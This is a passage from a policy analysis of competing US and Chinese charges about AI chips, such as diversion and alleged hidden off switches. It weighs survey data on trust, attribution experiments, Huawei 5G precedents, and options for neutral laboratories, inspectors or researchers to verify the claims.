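| Philippines | 56 / 40 | 68 / 50 | 56 / 15 |
| India | 45 / 23 | 39 / 25 | – |
| Brazil | 47 / 46 | 30 / 22 | – |
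| Germany | 27 / 33 | 16 / 28 | – |
| Japan | 50 / 11 | 25 / 7 | – |

The public and the opinion-makers often differ. Two-thirds of Malaysians had confidence in Xi, but only 36% of Malaysian opinion-makers trusted China. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since one concerns a president and the other a country. Lin and colleagues also let the opinion-makers answer "no comment", and 27% of the Malaysians did so for China. An official weighing a charge probably resembles the opinion-makers more than the public. But only about 40 of the Malaysian opinion-makers worked for the government, and the researchers did not pick respondents at random.

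In 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. Yanzhong Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, sees this more as an American decline than a Chinese surge. The medians partly support him, since the American fall accounts for about three-fifths of the change in the gap between the two countries. A ministry that relied on these polls would have given an American indictment much less weight in 2026 than in 2023, even if the purchase orders behind it were equally strong evidence.

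The survey question closest to this dispute is from a year earlier. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each power to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, so here the United States came out ahead of China. Because the countries and the year were also different, it is hard to say how much the change of question affected the result. The answers also closely followed people's general opinion of each power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

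None of these questions mentions chips, smuggling or hidden functions, and none measures how a ministry with its own lawyers and intelligence reports would weigh a specific charge. They also mix distrust of the accuser, which makes its charge weaker evidence, with distrust of the accused, which makes the charge more plausible before anyone has made it. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, against 45% for China. Someone who thinks the United States interferes that much might easily believe that an American chip has an off switch without thinking Beijing any more honest.

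People's reasons for distrust may matter more to Washington than the totals. Among Southeast Asian opinion-makers who distrusted the United States, 35% chose the reason that its economic and military power could be used to threaten their country, up from 27% in 2025. In Malaysia the figure was 41%. When Washington backs an accusation with the threat of licences and blacklisting, it may gain cooperation but also confirm this fear.

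### How audiences receive charges and counter-charges

Researchers have run experiments on this with cyberattacks, which resemble the chip dispute because the evidence is technical and the accuser often keeps it secret. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found that when it is uncertain who was responsible, people fall back on their existing political views of the suspected country. Allies get the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals do. If foreign audiences behave the same way, they will judge a vague charge about Inner Mongolia mostly by what they already think of China.

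People within one country can also disagree about whom to believe. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* examined how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack when those claims are endorsed by politicians, intelligence agencies or independent groups. It found polarisation, particularly over how threatening Russia is. When American politicians disagree about a charge, officials in Malaysia or Brazil should remember that some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the evidence.

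An accused government can also respond with a counter-accusation, a tactic known as whataboutism. *The diplomacy of Whataboutism and US foreign policy attitudes* (2024) tested this on the American public in two survey experiments. Whataboutism lowered support for criticising and penalising the accused country. Replies that cited similar and recent misdeeds worked best, and which country replied made little difference. American rebuttals often failed to undo the effect.

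Beijing has plenty of similar, recent material. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, in The Straits Times, cites a House committee's summary of testimony on 2 December, which states that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling H200s to China. Nvidia then sought edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes. Reuters had also reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October while it was on an American export blacklist. Governments that Washington now expects to turn away an Alibaba subsidiary could reasonably ask why Alibaba was consulted on the American rules.

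This sort of reply weakens the case for punishment but doesn't change the facts. At the Nuremberg trials, the lawyer for Admiral Karl Dönitz showed that the US Navy had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare. The judges still found that Dönitz had broken the rules, but did not base his sentence on those breaches. Similarly, licensing H200s to Alibaba doesn't make it less likely that Megaspeed diverted chips.

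Other survey experiments with Americans, on military aggression and human rights abuses, have tested how people respond when an international organisation contradicts a government. People were less willing to punish a government that denied breaking a rule or claimed that the rule didn't apply. When the organisation contradicted the denial, the denial no longer had an effect, but contradicting the claim that the rule didn't apply worked less well. A neutral finding might therefore not settle the chip dispute, because Beijing's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" is a claim that American rules don't apply. Inspectors could establish that a data centre in Johor rents Blackwells to a Chinese company, but not whether Washington has the right to forbid it.

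Governments may also be speaking mainly to people at home. *Strategies of Contestation* used a preregistered experiment on alleged breaches of torture, trade and chemical weapons rules. It found that governments can soften the backlash from an allegation and even gain politically from it, but that their supporters' foreign policy views limit which replies they can use. A defiant answer from Beijing may therefore reflect what Chinese audiences want to hear, and foreign officials should be slow to treat it as a sign of guilt.

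These experiments are only a rough guide. None of them concerned AI chips, and the whataboutism and attribution experiments tested Americans, who live in one of the two accusing countries. Members of the public also don't face consequences for what they believe, whereas a trade minister might.

### What would acting on a charge cost?

A third state that believes an American charge about diversion or remote access has to police its own data centres by finding out who rents the chips, turning some customers away and perhaps opening its records to American officials. A state that doubts the charge faces much the same demands and the same sort of penalties for refusing them, as in Malaysia's case.

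A third state that believes the Chinese charge has to consider giving up the leading chips. Beijing has threatened no comparable penalty for ignoring the charge. Huawei, the obvious alternative, produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Chinese customers want most of Huawei's output.

Suppose a data centre full of Nvidia chips is worth 100 points to a country, the best alternative is worth 30, and the country would lose 400 points if someone switched the chips off in a crisis. It should give up the Nvidia chips only if the chance of that happening is above 70 ÷ 400, or 17.5%. If its government is certain that the off switch exists but thinks there is only a 5% chance that Washington would ever use it against a friendly country, it should keep the chips. A country that expected a serious conflict with Washington would decide differently on the same evidence.

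Partial responses are easier. A government could keep American chips out of its military and ministries but let private companies use them, roughly as Beijing's guidance on the H20 did. It could also run some of its services on a second make of chip. Such precautions make sense even if a government has fairly little confidence in the charge, so they are weak evidence that it accepts the charge.

The Chinese charge also concerned only the H20, while data centres outside China mostly want H200s and Blackwells. Proof of a hidden function in the H20 would be alarming, but engineers would still have to check the other models for it.

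Foreign coverage did little to help anyone judge the H20 charge. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) repeated the regulator's claim that "serious security issues" had been exposed and named the three Chinese laws the regulator was invoking, but it contained no test results. Although TRT World is a state broadcaster funded by the Turkish government, the article isn't evidence of that government's opinion.

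Governments have a longer record of responding to American warnings about a Chinese supplier, Huawei. For years Washington argued that Beijing could use the company's 5G mobile network equipment to spy on or disrupt other countries, but published little proof.

- **Britain** decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In July it banned new purchases. In between, Washington had cut Huawei off from many chips, and British officials doubted that they could still vouch for the equipment.
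- **The European Union** advised its members in January 2020 to restrict high-risk suppliers, without naming Huawei, and left the decisions to them.
- **India** left Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after a deadly clash on its border with China.
- **Brazil** allowed Huawei into its commercial networks but planned a separate government network with stricter rules for suppliers.
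- **The United Arab Emirates** kept Huawei in its phone networks. But G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later.

The Emirati case shows the difference between belief and compliance most clearly. American suspicion of Chinese hardware was much the same in telecoms and AI, but a phone company could get good equipment from Huawei, while an AI company could not get chips as good as Nvidia's elsewhere. Britain's reversal also followed a change in Huawei's supplies, without any new proof of spying. India had its own quarrel with Beijing, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it found the American warnings convincing.

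These precedents suggest that most governments will go along with American charges about AI chips, whatever the evidence, as long as American companies make the best chips.

### Who could check the evidence?

A neutral check would help most where governments disagree about the accuser. In the earlier worked example, a government that considers the accuser careless puts the chance of a violation at 39% after a charge, while one that considers the accuser careful puts it at 79%. If an independent inspector then finds the trace, the estimates rise to 91% and 98%, narrowing the gap from 40 points to 7.

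Beijing has in effect asked for such a check before. In 2015 Washington blamed China for breaking into the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on government employees. *Cyber Attrition* recounts that Beijing called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". It also considers whether a new institution could make findings about cyberattacks that people in different countries would believe. *Understanding transnational attribution* argues for experts who don't work for any state, because governments decide whether to blame someone based on the political stakes and can be deceitful about it.

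| Candidate | What it would need | Mandate today |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral laboratory | Sample chips from a source neither side controls, design documents, legal permission to share them | None for AI chips |
| Joint inspection team | A list of sites, short-notice access, the right to open servers | None, apart from a narrow arrangement for visits to Chinese buyers |
| UN scientific panel | A wider mandate and both governments' consent to visits | To review research only |
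| Independent researchers | Public model weights, rented chips | Needs none |

**A neutral laboratory** suits the H20 charge best. The network of laboratories approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could serve as a model. In 2018 they confirmed Britain's finding about which nerve agent had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, but did not say who had used it. A chip laboratory would probably face the same limit, since it could identify a hidden circuit without showing who had ordered it.

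Because a clean result can't rule out a hidden function, the laboratory would also have to show how good it is at finding one. Organisers could plant off switches in the firmware of some test chips and mix those chips with ordinary ones. If the examiners found eight out of ten planted switches and raised no false alarms, a clean result on the H20 would lower a 30% chance of a hidden switch to about 8%. This assumes that a real switch would be no better hidden than the planted ones, which Beijing would surely dispute.

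Britain has tried something similar with Huawei. From 2010 the company paid for a centre in Banbury where specialists examined its products, and a board led by British cybersecurity officials later oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering, but the officials did not blame them on interference by the Chinese state. These findings are more believable because neither Washington nor Huawei can have been entirely pleased with them. The specialists struggled to confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in the equipment, and a chip laboratory would have the same difficulty.

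Choosing the host country would be awkward. Lin and colleagues found that Southeast Asian opinion-makers trust Japan most, at 66%, followed by the European Union at 56%. Japan would suit many of the countries that have to judge the charges, but Beijing would probably reject it because Japan is an American ally.

**A joint inspection team** could visit data centres. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s. The US and China have a more limited arrangement. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials can visit Chinese buyers of controlled American goods when China's commerce ministry agrees to arrange it. They could use these visits to check on licensed H200s, but the visits would help little with smuggled Blackwells, because nobody has declared where those chips are.

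American officials sometimes give Beijing good reasons to be less open. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She defended talks on AI safety as "how we get visibility into where China is going", and added that a country that cuts itself off can't understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was trying to persuade Americans that the talks were worthwhile, but a Chinese security official who read her remarks could conclude that American inspectors would also come to look for vulnerabilities to exploit.

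Scholars have achieved more than governments here. Task forces from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies spent over half a year studying the public attribution of cyberattacks. They disagreed on basic matters, including how the dispute began, but published six articles and a joint set of conclusions and recommendations. A similar group could agree on what counts as good evidence that a chip had been diverted, though it would have no right to enter a data centre.

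**The UN** General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025 to summarise existing research on non-military AI without prescribing policy. The panel can't inspect anything, and Washington has said it rejects international control of AI. But reviewing a published method is close to the panel's purpose, so it could assess whether the fingerprint in DeepSeek's model weights reliably identifies Blackwell chips. If it confirmed the method, a government could use the finding without relying on a former OpenAI researcher.

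**Independent researchers** could do that work sooner. A university in Jakarta or São Paulo could repeat Unemployment Labs' tests. If several groups in different countries got the same result, governments that trust neither Washington nor Beijing could accept it. The researchers would still need the data centre operator's cooperation to learn where the chips were.
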